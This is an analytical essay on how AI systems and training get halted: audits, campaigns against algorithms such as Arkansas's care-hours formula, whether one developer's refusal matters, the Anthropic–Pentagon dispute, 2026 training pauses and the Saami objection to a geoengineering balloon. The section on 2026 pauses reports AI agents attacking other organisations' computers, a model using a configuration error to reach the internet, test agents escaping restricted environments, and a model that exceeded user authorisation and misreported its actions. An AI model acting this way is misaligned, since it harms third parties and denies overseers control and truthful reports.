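An audit reduces the scale of training only if the auditors can block training runs. Auditors who review ten planned runs a year and block three have reduced the amount of training. If they approve all ten, they have only licensed it, and a developer that later causes harm can point to their approval.

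Aguirre's limit on computation does better because it would prevent the largest runs and take away some of developers' means. It would probably fail the funding test, because *Keep The Future Human* says its limits would leave room for "an enormous AI and AI hardware industry". Scientist AI would also fail that test, because Bengio and colleagues want developers and governments to invest in it.

Failing the test matters less to someone who doesn't want to abolish AI. An evaluation that leads a company to fix dangerous advice about medicine doses doesn't shrink the industry, but it protects the blind people who already ask chatbots about doses. Critical Resistance designed its questions for people who want policing to end, whereas most people who want to narrow AI would like much of it to continue.

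Auditors can show that a general model is dangerous by finding one seriously harmful thing it will do, such as carrying out a real attack on a company's computers, but they can't show that it is safe across uses nobody has listed. The law could therefore let auditors block a general model but bar its developer from citing their failure to block it as proof of safety.

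## What makes organisations drop AI systems, and whether they stay dropped

Auditors can block a system only where the law lets them, and most organisations that have dropped AI systems after public criticism chose to do so themselves. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns to get rid of an algorithm, in fields from hiring to policing, 16 of them outside the United States. By the time they wrote, in 2024, organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms. The researchers picked cases that covered a range of fields and had enough public documents to study, so this figure is not a success rate for such campaigns. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it, which means PredPol could count as abandoned while it still had contracts with dozens of American cities.

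### Six phases of a campaign

Johnson and colleagues divided the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

- Discovery: people learn that the algorithm exists, or that it does harm. Pittsburgh used its crime predictions for over a year before a public report revealed them.
- Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, home care nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that legal aid groups and researchers could estimate what a proposed care formula would do.
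- Dissemination: critics publicise what they have found. Oregon's human services department dropped its child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story.
- Dialogue: the owner responds. When an Instagram user described harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an executive there accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation.
- Decision: the owner repairs the algorithm, leaves it alone or drops it, or a court or legislature forces the owner to stop.
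- Death: the owner shuts the algorithm down and deals with its past decisions. Most owners left those decisions in place. British exam boards, which replaced every grade their algorithm had assigned, were an exception.

Organisations dropped consumer products faster than systems that officials used on people who might not know about them. They also found it easier to drop a stand-alone chatbot than software that other procedures relied on. Early public notice, access for outside auditors and press coverage helped critics. Lawsuits worked but took years. In an Idaho case over care budgets, lawyers put in 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts.

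These patterns come from reading case histories, so they don't establish causes. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice is likely to attract a lot of publicity and be shut down, but its owner might have shut it down even with less publicity.

### The Arkansas care-hours algorithm

Before 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home help disabled people received through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. In January 2016 the state began using a formula called RUGs. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a nurse asked each patient 286 questions, and the software sorted patients into levels of need, each with a standard number of hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016), a charity that gives free legal help, sued on behalf of two people whose care the state had cut by 43% and 22% although their health had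 not improved. During the litigation, according to The Markup (2020), advocates discovered that the company implementing the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which had reduced the hours of hundreds of people.

In May 2018 a judge ruled against the formula because the state had not told the public clearly enough what it was changing, not because of that mistake. The Arkansas Department of Human Services notes that he barred the formula only until the department adopted the rule properly. The department issued an emergency rule, saying it had no other way to assess people, though Legal Aid's lawyer replied that nurses could have gone back to using their judgement. It then held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule. The judge lifted his ban that October, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, and the department switched to a different method in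 January 2019.

Johnson and colleagues write that the state decommissioned RUGs after a court invalidated the formula. The lawsuit probably contributed, but the state had won back the right to use the formula before replacing it.

Some people lost care under the replacement as well. The new assessment reduced Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, from 33 hours of help a week to 24. She said in her lawsuit that she had to skip about one meal a day, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The state made the cut while she was appealing, when she had a right to keep her hours. She and two others later won a settlement of $460,000, including legal costs. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) makes clear that the settlement concerned cuts in 2019, under the new system, although Johnson and colleagues present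 it as compensation for the original algorithm. The settlement also obliged the department to improve its appeals procedure for all of the roughly 11,000 people in the programme.

### Public scandals and quiet cancellations

A fight like the one in Arkansas leaves court records and news stories, but a company that drops a project after an internal meeting usually leaves neither. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for both kinds of case. They took 2,109 entries from a public database of AI incidents and controversies and searched the owners' recorded responses for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", which left 143 entries. They removed 52 of these, for example because no AI was involved or the owner had brought the system back. In 77 of the remaining 91 cases (85%), the owner had abandoned the system after deploying it.

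They also surveyed people who work on AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned systems, 5 that respondents thought the organisation should have abandoned, and 23 that respondents considered justified.

The table below compares the reasons, and one system can have several. Where Chappidi and Singh's incident counts differ between their text and their summary table, both figures appear. The survey totals in their summary table cover 17 systems, including the 5 that organisations kept, so the last column uses their case list to count only the 12 abandoned systems.

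| Reason for abandonment | 91 incident cases | 17 survey cases | 12 abandoned survey cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from users, staff or others | 48 in the text, 45 in the table | 8 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 38 in the text, 37 in the table | 1 | 1 |
| Technical problems in development | 26 in the text, 23 in the table | 14 | 11 |
| Lack of money, skills, time or computing power | 4 | 9 | 6 |
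| Organisational reasons, such as changed priorities | 3 in the text, 10 in the table | 9 | 8 |

The inconsistent counts cannot explain such a large contrast between ethical and technical reasons. The evidence on resources is weaker than the survey totals suggest, because shortages contributed to only half of the 12 abandonments, fewer than organisational reasons did.

One team in the survey wanted to identify high-risk labour operations, apparently in fishing, but struggled to get reliable records of which vessels had broken the rules, and stopped while still defining the problem. Most respondents described no formal procedure for deciding whether to go ahead. The five systems that organisations kept provide rare evidence of objections that failed. In one case, a practitioner warned a client that software for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an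 AI-integrated solution first".

Incident databases can show what public controversies are about, but they favour scandals, and a project that runs out of data seldom causes one. The survey includes projects that were abandoned early, but it is very small, and its respondents volunteered through channels such as LinkedIn and mailing lists. Both sources also depend on the reasons people give for dropping a system. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, worried about misinformation, but when Stanford withdrew it, a spokesperson cited only the cost of maintaining it.

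Neither source measures how often people try to stop a system and fail. If employees' objections stopped five projects, a study of dropped systems would find the same five whether the employees had objected to ten projects or a thousand.

Government systems show both patterns. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand et al., 2022) identifies 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Governments stopped 31 after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition, although some of the police forces concerned may already have tried it.

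Officials' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, critical journalism to 24 and legal action to 19. Redden and colleagues relied on experts' tips and public documents, so they too would have missed quiet cancellations.

Evidence that a system is failing doesn't always stop it quickly. Australia's "robodebt" system, which wrongly told people they had been overpaid benefits, ran for nearly four years despite government reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The German state of Baden-Württemberg had a better procedure for its predictive policing software. It invited outsiders to evaluate the software during a trial, and their review informed its decision not to adopt it.

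Officials may find it easier to admit that a tool performs badly than that it is unjust. This gives campaigners a practical reason to criticise its performance, even though such criticism can go out of date.

### How dropped systems come back

Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that owners had reinstated, and Johnson and colleagues counted products that survived elsewhere, so neither study shows what share of dropped systems stayed dropped. Both describe ways that systems return.

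Some dropped systems move to another place. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued running them in Pittsburgh. PredPol's software outlasted the company's contracts with Los Angeles and Palo Alto, and in 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, bought some of PredPol's intellectual property. Other systems come back after a delay. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

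An owner can also remove the part of a system that people objected to. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants. That addressed complaints about reading faces, but not Wang and colleagues' objections to predicting job performance. Whether the change repaired the software or was a way to avoid abandoning it depends on which objection was right.

A similar system can also appear under another government. Johnson and colleagues name interRAI as the developer of the Arkansas algorithm, and in 2025 Nebraska introduced an interRAI assessment for people with disabilities, though nothing shows that it uses the same formula. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that nearly 600 people had their funding cut. One of them, a 45-year-old man who cannot speak and has a breathing tube that needs suctioning, now shares an aide at his day programme with two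 other people. None of the first 238 families to appeal had won. The state says 717 more people have gained access to services, and a campaign to withdraw the assessment would have to take that into account.

A Nebraskan whose funding fell by 35% has sued, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. One of his arguments is that the state never properly adopted its criteria as rules. If he wins only on that ground, Nebraska may be able to adopt the criteria properly, as Arkansas did.

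How long a system stays dropped therefore depends partly on why its owner dropped it. Many survey respondents expected their organisation to try again, for example once it had more time or staff. A legal ban should last longer, though councils have reversed bans on police software. An objection to the task itself could last longer still, but organisations rarely gave that reason.

### Which pressures work on a frontier developer

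Johnson and colleagues warn that their six phases may not describe generative or multi-purpose AI, so these cases are an uncertain guide to frontier models. The cases do suggest which pressures would be weaker for those models.

Organisations often drop a single-purpose AI system because it performs poorly. When a model has many uses, poor performance in one usually ends only that use, because it is a weak reason to stop training the model. A hospital may drop a chatbot that misreads prescriptions while the developer goes on selling the same model to programmers.

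Cost could stop frontier training if investors lost patience. Chappidi and Singh cite reporting that subscriptions bring in much less than frontier models cost to maintain. But a developer can run at a loss for as long as investors expect later profits, and a profitable developer doesn't need them to be patient. When cost leads smaller organisations to drop their own systems, it can even help the largest developers. Three organisations in the survey gave up projects and reported that outsourcing was cheaper or easier. One of them had been building a language model to compete with the industry's. Each of these decisions counts as an abandonment, but may have given another AI company a customer.

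Liability has more potential if it falls on the developer. A supplier has little reason to withdraw a product if only its customers pay for the harm. Johnson and colleagues complain that Arkansas paid the whole settlement and interRAI paid nothing, but this is a poor example because the settlement concerned the state's handling of appeals. Even a developer that does pay may carry on, as Anthropic did after settling with authors. To stop a profitable model, a court would have to order its withdrawal or award damages larger than the developer expects to earn from it.

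Public pressure has worked fastest on products like chatbots. The Korean start-up ScatterLab, for instance, disabled its chatbot Lee-Luda after criticism spread online, and could do so without disrupting other companies' services. Clinics, schools and software firms build their own services on frontier models, however, and they would object to a sudden withdrawal much as Arkansas officials did when they claimed an emergency. Critics of frontier AI therefore have a better chance before a model's release than after other organisations have come to depend on it. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to plan and budget for working without an algorithm, which would weaken the excuse of an emergency.

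The cases offer even less precedent for a legal halt to training. The relevant policies that Johnson and colleagues found all banned the use of a technology, not its development. Frontier developers have sometimes paused training themselves, but they keep their data, code and chips, and can start again when the pressure eases. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for returning to an abandoned system. For a halted training run, those conditions would have to specify what the developer must show before resuming, and who checks it.

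## Does one developer's refusal change the outcome?

If a frontier developer stops training until it has met certain conditions, a competitor may train an equally capable model in the meantime. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else will do what a refuser declines to do. If replaceability is complete, the refuser loses money and influence without protecting anyone.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

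The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in the title of his 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his cases, a scientist who disapproves of chemical and biological weapons could take a job developing them. If the scientist turns the job down, another scientist will take it, and the weapons will exist either way.

Glover used his best-known example to answer a slightly different excuse, that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. A hundred bandits each steal a villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every villager instead. Each can now say that he made no noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that tiny harms must count as fractions of the whole. This is a good answer to an engineer who contributes a little code to a harmful system, but not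 to the scientist. A bandit who refuses to steal leaves each villager with one more bean, but if another chemist immediately takes the job the scientist refuses, the amount of weapons research stays the same.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that acts can be wrong as a set even when no single one changes the result. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day. Each can truthfully say that the public would have been in danger even without its release. If that excused them both, neither would be responsible for the danger they created together.

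Avoiding complicity is another reason to refuse. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for the wrongs they knowingly join in, even if those wrongs would have happened without them. Glover discussed a stricter version from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who held that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover doubted that anyone should follow such a rule regardless of the consequences for other people. Avoiding complicity can justify a refusal even when somebody else builds the weapon or model anyway, but the refusal then doesn't protect anyone from it.

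Refusal can also influence other people. Glover noted that one person's decision has side effects, such as making the next person more or less willing to do the same. A chemist whose colleagues have all turned a job down may hesitate to take it, whereas the excuse depends on everyone else's behaviour being fixed.

Frontier developers often add that whoever replaced them would be less careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that he founded the company partly on the idea that its existence could make the whole industry safer. He admits that a leading company influences its rivals more strongly but also makes the field move faster. That admission weakens any claim that Anthropic's absence would make no difference. Other developers could still move just as fast without a particular company while taking less care, but the company would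 need evidence for both claims.

### How much time one abstention would buy

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single capabilities index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the index, and a rival model released two days earlier scored 165. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

Suppose OpenAI had never trained Astra and nothing else had changed. The frontier would have stood at 165 and taken another 2/14 of a year, or about 52 days, to reach 167. Now suppose there was a 10% chance that OpenAI's abstention would persuade every rival to join a one-year pause. The expected delay would then be 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 365, or about 83 days, which is about 60% longer than the direct delay alone.

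The table repeats the calculation for a longer lead and a better chance of persuading rivals.

| Leader's margin | No chance that rivals join | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 52 days | 83 days | 209 days |
| 7 points | 183 days | 201 days | 274 days |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the chance that rivals would join, and a gap of two points may be too small to be meaningful. The calculation also leaves out what would happen to the leader's customers, chips and researchers. If they moved to a rival, the delay could shrink or disappear. If rivals were learning from the leader's products or spending heavily to catch up, its absence could slow them down. The calculation also doesn't cover whether anyone would use the extra days to make AI safer.

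### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter against it the following year, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms.

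Google's withdrawal may have slowed the programme at first, but the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main contractor for what is now the Maven Smart System. It won a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion a year later.

The protest had more effect on what people expected of technology companies. Workers elsewhere copied it, though not always successfully. Microsoft employees objected in 2019 to a contract to supply headsets to the US Army, but the company kept it. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but these govern how it uses AI in war and don't rule out weapons. Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in February 2025. The refusal therefore changed Google's behaviour for about seven years but had much less effect on Maven.

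### Three companies stop selling facial recognition to police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Within days Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress passed a law grounded in human rights.

Three large companies made similar decisions within a week, which suggests that IBM's decision influenced its competitors. But all three were under pressure from the protests, so IBM's example may not have persuaded the other two. None of the three dominated the police market, and specialist suppliers such as NEC and Clearview AI kept selling. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a woman named Woodruff in 2023, they were using another company's software.

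The promises had mixed results. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. Congress has not passed the law that Microsoft set as a condition. IBM agreed in 2023 to work on a British government system for matching fingerprints and faces, and denied that this broke its promise. Some American states restricted police use of the technology after the moratoria, but cities had begun banning it in 2019, so the moratoria were not the only cause.

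### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic accepted some military work. Claude was already running in classified American systems when, in February 2026, the company rejected a demand from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to remove limits on its use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The Pentagon wanted access for every lawful purpose. In March it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. It cancelled the company's military contracts and barred other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

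Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that within hours OpenAI announced a replacement deal to supply models for classified networks, and that the deal left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. OpenAI said publicly that its agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance. If it did, OpenAI's contract kept part of Anthropic's limit, but the limit's value would depend on the exact wording and on who enforced it.

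Replacing Claude took longer than signing that deal. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department gave itself until 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic. That was almost seven months after the designation. A supplier whose product is already built into a customer's work is harder to replace than one bidding for a new contract.

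The dispute also produced two rulings on what a government may do to a company that refuses. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic through its unrelated business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

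In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The government had evidence that Claude had declined to answer questions from some researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the model might fail during active operations. It also held that this law does not require hostile intent, a reading the dissenting judge rejected.

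The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could now use this power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

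If the ruling stands, Anthropic's experience may discourage other developers from refusing. Competitors have seen it lose military contracts and, by its own estimate, billions of dollars in business. But they have also seen it raise $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, so refusing the Pentagon did not ruin it. A smaller company that depended on defence work might not survive the same treatment.

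### A pledge to pause and its revision

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition follows the logic of replaceability. In the calculation above, abstaining gains 52 days if the company is two points ahead and a year if it is 14 points ahead. But frontier developers seldom have long leads, so the condition will seldom require a pause. Anthropic would also judge its own lead, and it would have a strong commercial reason to call that lead small.

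Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had hoped the 2023 policy would inspire competitors and become a model for regulation. According to Attack of the Fanboy, many companies did publish long reports on risk, but none made quite the same promise to pause, and no federal AI law followed. Companies followed Anthropic's example where it was easy to do so, which is disappointing for the signalling argument because the promise to pause was the part that could have slowed anyone down. The policy's admirers can reply that published risk reports still let outsiders see dangers that companies would otherwise keep private.

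### What developers paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work after their agents attacked other organisations' computers. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. It also held back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, but continued smaller training and tests, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

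Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return. Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping" (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

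OpenAI paused training for a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

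At 14 points a year, 11 days amount to about 0.4 points on Epoch's index, too little for anyone to notice. But the pause also benefited other companies, whether or not they had paused. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the tests exposed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses, and Brotli's developers released a corrected version. OpenAI could perhaps have run those tests without pausing, though it might not have given them the same priority.

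OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less likely than its predecessor to avoid tasks, but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or accurately report what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* says that OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new date. OpenAI had already trained the model and refused only to release it. Gangwar's (2026) *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September.

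The table shows how far these decisions still applied at the start of December 2026. It includes Anthropic's decision, announced on 30 November, to delay its next model.

| Decision | What continued meanwhile | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face intrusion | Smaller training runs and tests | Over; OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August |
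| Anthropic's summer pause | Other model development | Over after several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Security tests using agents | Over; training resumed on 1 October |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of other GPT-6 models | No new date announced with the cancellation |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | Smaller research runs | In force until January at the earliest |

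### Whether competitors followed Amodei

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He distinguished this from halting, since training would continue. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with an employee's access, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two depend on other people.

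He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. A company with a 52-day lead can't provide that much time alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but competition, profit and the White House's wish to stay ahead of China discourage this.

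The first responses were quick. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended similar steps across the industry. Keeping the promise has been harder. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the same full access as employees, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

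Companies kept releasing models after endorsing a slower pace. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may have nearly finished those models when Amodei's essay appeared, so the launches don't prove that it ignored the essay. But a company's public agreement is evidently a poor guide to what it will do in the next two months.

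In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to help develop more capable ones, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the company's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

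The six-week pause sets Anthropic back, but it can delay the frontier by six weeks at most, and only if no competitor would have reached the same point first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research runs will make up some of the lost time.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay a few hours later. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before each threshold. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they also asked for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. Neither UA.News nor Business Standard reports that OpenAI matched the six-week delay. The request for common standards suggests why a competitor might hesitate to delay.

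Amodei describes how hiring can spread good practices between AI companies. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi finds this plausible but worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. Hiring also spreads some practices better than others. A competitor can give evaluators access to attract a researcher, but a long pause might drive away researchers who want to train new models.

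### When refusing alone can work

A developer has the best chance of bringing about a joint pause when few rivals could take its place. Suppose each rival independently has a 50% chance of joining. The chance that all of them join is 25% with two rivals and about 3% with five. Police facial recognition had too many suppliers for three companies to end sales by withdrawing. Frontier training has fewer competitors, though one determined company or government could still defeat a pause.

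A developer with a long lead can gain time by pausing even if no other developer pauses. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a company that paused alone would gain a few months at most, while a joint pause by all the American companies could last up to a year before a Chinese developer caught up. The companies therefore have a stronger reason to pause together than any of them has to pause alone.

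A refusal is more useful to others when the developer publishes its reasons. OpenAI said what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, so competitors can check their own models for the same faults, and customers can ask whether they have done so. If OpenAI had quietly dropped the model, they wouldn't have known what to look for. A developer may sometimes need to keep details secret for security, for instance while a flaw in widely used software is unfixed, but Brotli's case shows that a developer can publish them once a fix exists.

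Under a conditional pledge, a company promises to stop if named competitors also stop and outsiders can verify it. It would give up almost nothing by signing first, since the promise takes effect only when the others have signed. Fudan University summarises a report that recommends this kind of pause, with laboratories in several countries suspending work together, because a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

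In the earlier example, a conditional pledge gives up the 52-day delay that an unconditional abstention would produce if nobody followed. To match the unconditional abstention's expected delay of 83 days, it would have to raise the chance of a joint one-year pause from 10% to about 23%. That seems possible, because competitors would no longer fear that the first company to sign would change its mind and race ahead. But the others could sign knowing that one competitor never will, or argue for months about whether someone had met the conditions. Competition law is another obstacle, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

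Amodei has not pledged to halt if other developers do. He writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are so great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could do so safely. thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain how the company would discover it was wrong, and asks him to answer a question from another blogger, Scott Alexander: would he want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined? If he said yes, competitors and governments would know what they had to arrange, but if he said no, his main reason for continuing would not be that others would build AI anyway.

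## Who may refuse on behalf of everyone affected?

If every frontier developer agreed to pause, a few executives would be deciding for billions of people, just as they do when they keep training. Two smaller refusals had firmer authority because the work was aimed at an identifiable group with a body able to speak for it. The Havasupai could object to research on schizophrenia because the blood came from their own members, the findings would concern them as a people, and their tribal council could say no. Santa Cruz's council was in a similar position when it banned software that police would have used on the city's residents.

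A frontier model affects people in every country, including those who never use it, so no single group should decide alone whether to build it. Developers usually train these models in places where most of the people affected can't vote. No existing body represents all of them, since the United Nations represents governments rather than individuals.

Refusing locally also protects people less. A town that keeps AI models out of its schools, clinics and offices gives up whatever help they would have provided, but an attack by someone else's AI agents could still shut down the company that stores the clinics' records. Hugging Face had no say in the tests that led OpenAI's agents to break into its systems.

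### The Saami Council and Harvard's balloon

The closest precedent comes from solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. One proposed method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread fine particles high in the atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Anyone who did this on a large scale would change the climate for people who had never agreed to it.

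Harvard researchers designed the SCoPEx project to study how such particles behave by releasing a small amount of chalk-like material from a balloon about 20 kilometres up. They planned a first flight for June 2021 from near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. According to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021), this flight would only have tested whether the balloon could later carry the release equipment.

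Kiruna is in Sápmi, the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. The researchers had not consulted them. The Saami Council, a non-governmental organisation founded in 1956, heard about the flight from other Indigenous campaigners, who had already opposed a planned test near Tucson, Arizona. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), an academic account of the dispute, finds no sign that supporters of the project tried to persuade the Council.

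In February 2021 the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee. *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* summarises their objections, including a risk of catastrophic consequences and the failure to consult the Saami or Swedish society. They also complained that nearly all the committee's members were American citizens or residents. They warned that the prospect of geoengineering could weaken pressure to cut emissions, and that the planet could warm very quickly if someone started the cooling and then stopped. They demanded a full global consensus before any such research went ahead.

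The Saami Council's *Petition* accepted that the balloon test might have little or no local effect, but called it a first step towards making the technology legitimate. The Council's vice-president, Åsa Larsson Blind, confirmed this in an interview with C2G (2022), an initiative on governing climate technologies. She objected to the idea of controlling the atmosphere when societies should be changing how they live.

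At the end of March 2021, Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs the launch site, called off the SCoPEx flight. The researchers suspended the project in August 2023, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that its leader, Frank Keutsch, was no longer pursuing it. In *An Update on SCoPEx*, Shaw and Stock gave no reason on the university's behalf. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous people.

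The Saami objection probably contributed a good deal to stopping the flight, although Greenpeace Sweden and other groups had written to the Swedish government weeks earlier. The Council had no legal power to forbid the flight and succeeded because a university and a public company were willing to listen. A less cautious organisation might not have listened.

### Speaking for one place and speaking for the world

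C2G asked Larsson Blind whether the right of people living near a test to refuse it is greater than the right of people elsewhere, such as in tropical countries, to want it. She didn't claim that it is. She called for international discussions in which Indigenous peoples could participate fully, and said the Council had spoken up because the Saami would "also be affected", not because they would be affected more. Her claim that the Saami should be heard is hard to fault.

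The Council went further and organised a letter to Harvard, signed by more than 30 Indigenous organisations, opposing solar geoengineering in any ecosystem. Meeting that demand would also decide the matter for people in hot countries who might want the research. Northeastern University's *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* reports that the climate scientist Ken Caldeira thinks the world may one day urgently need solar geoengineering. If research had to wait for a full global consensus, one opponent could block it forever.

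The Council could reply that anyone who imposes a risk on the whole world should need the whole world's agreement. This is persuasive against cooling the planet but less so against a balloon that would have collected measurements. It is stronger against a frontier training run, because the run produces the model. OpenAI's agents also did real damage during tests, before anyone released them.

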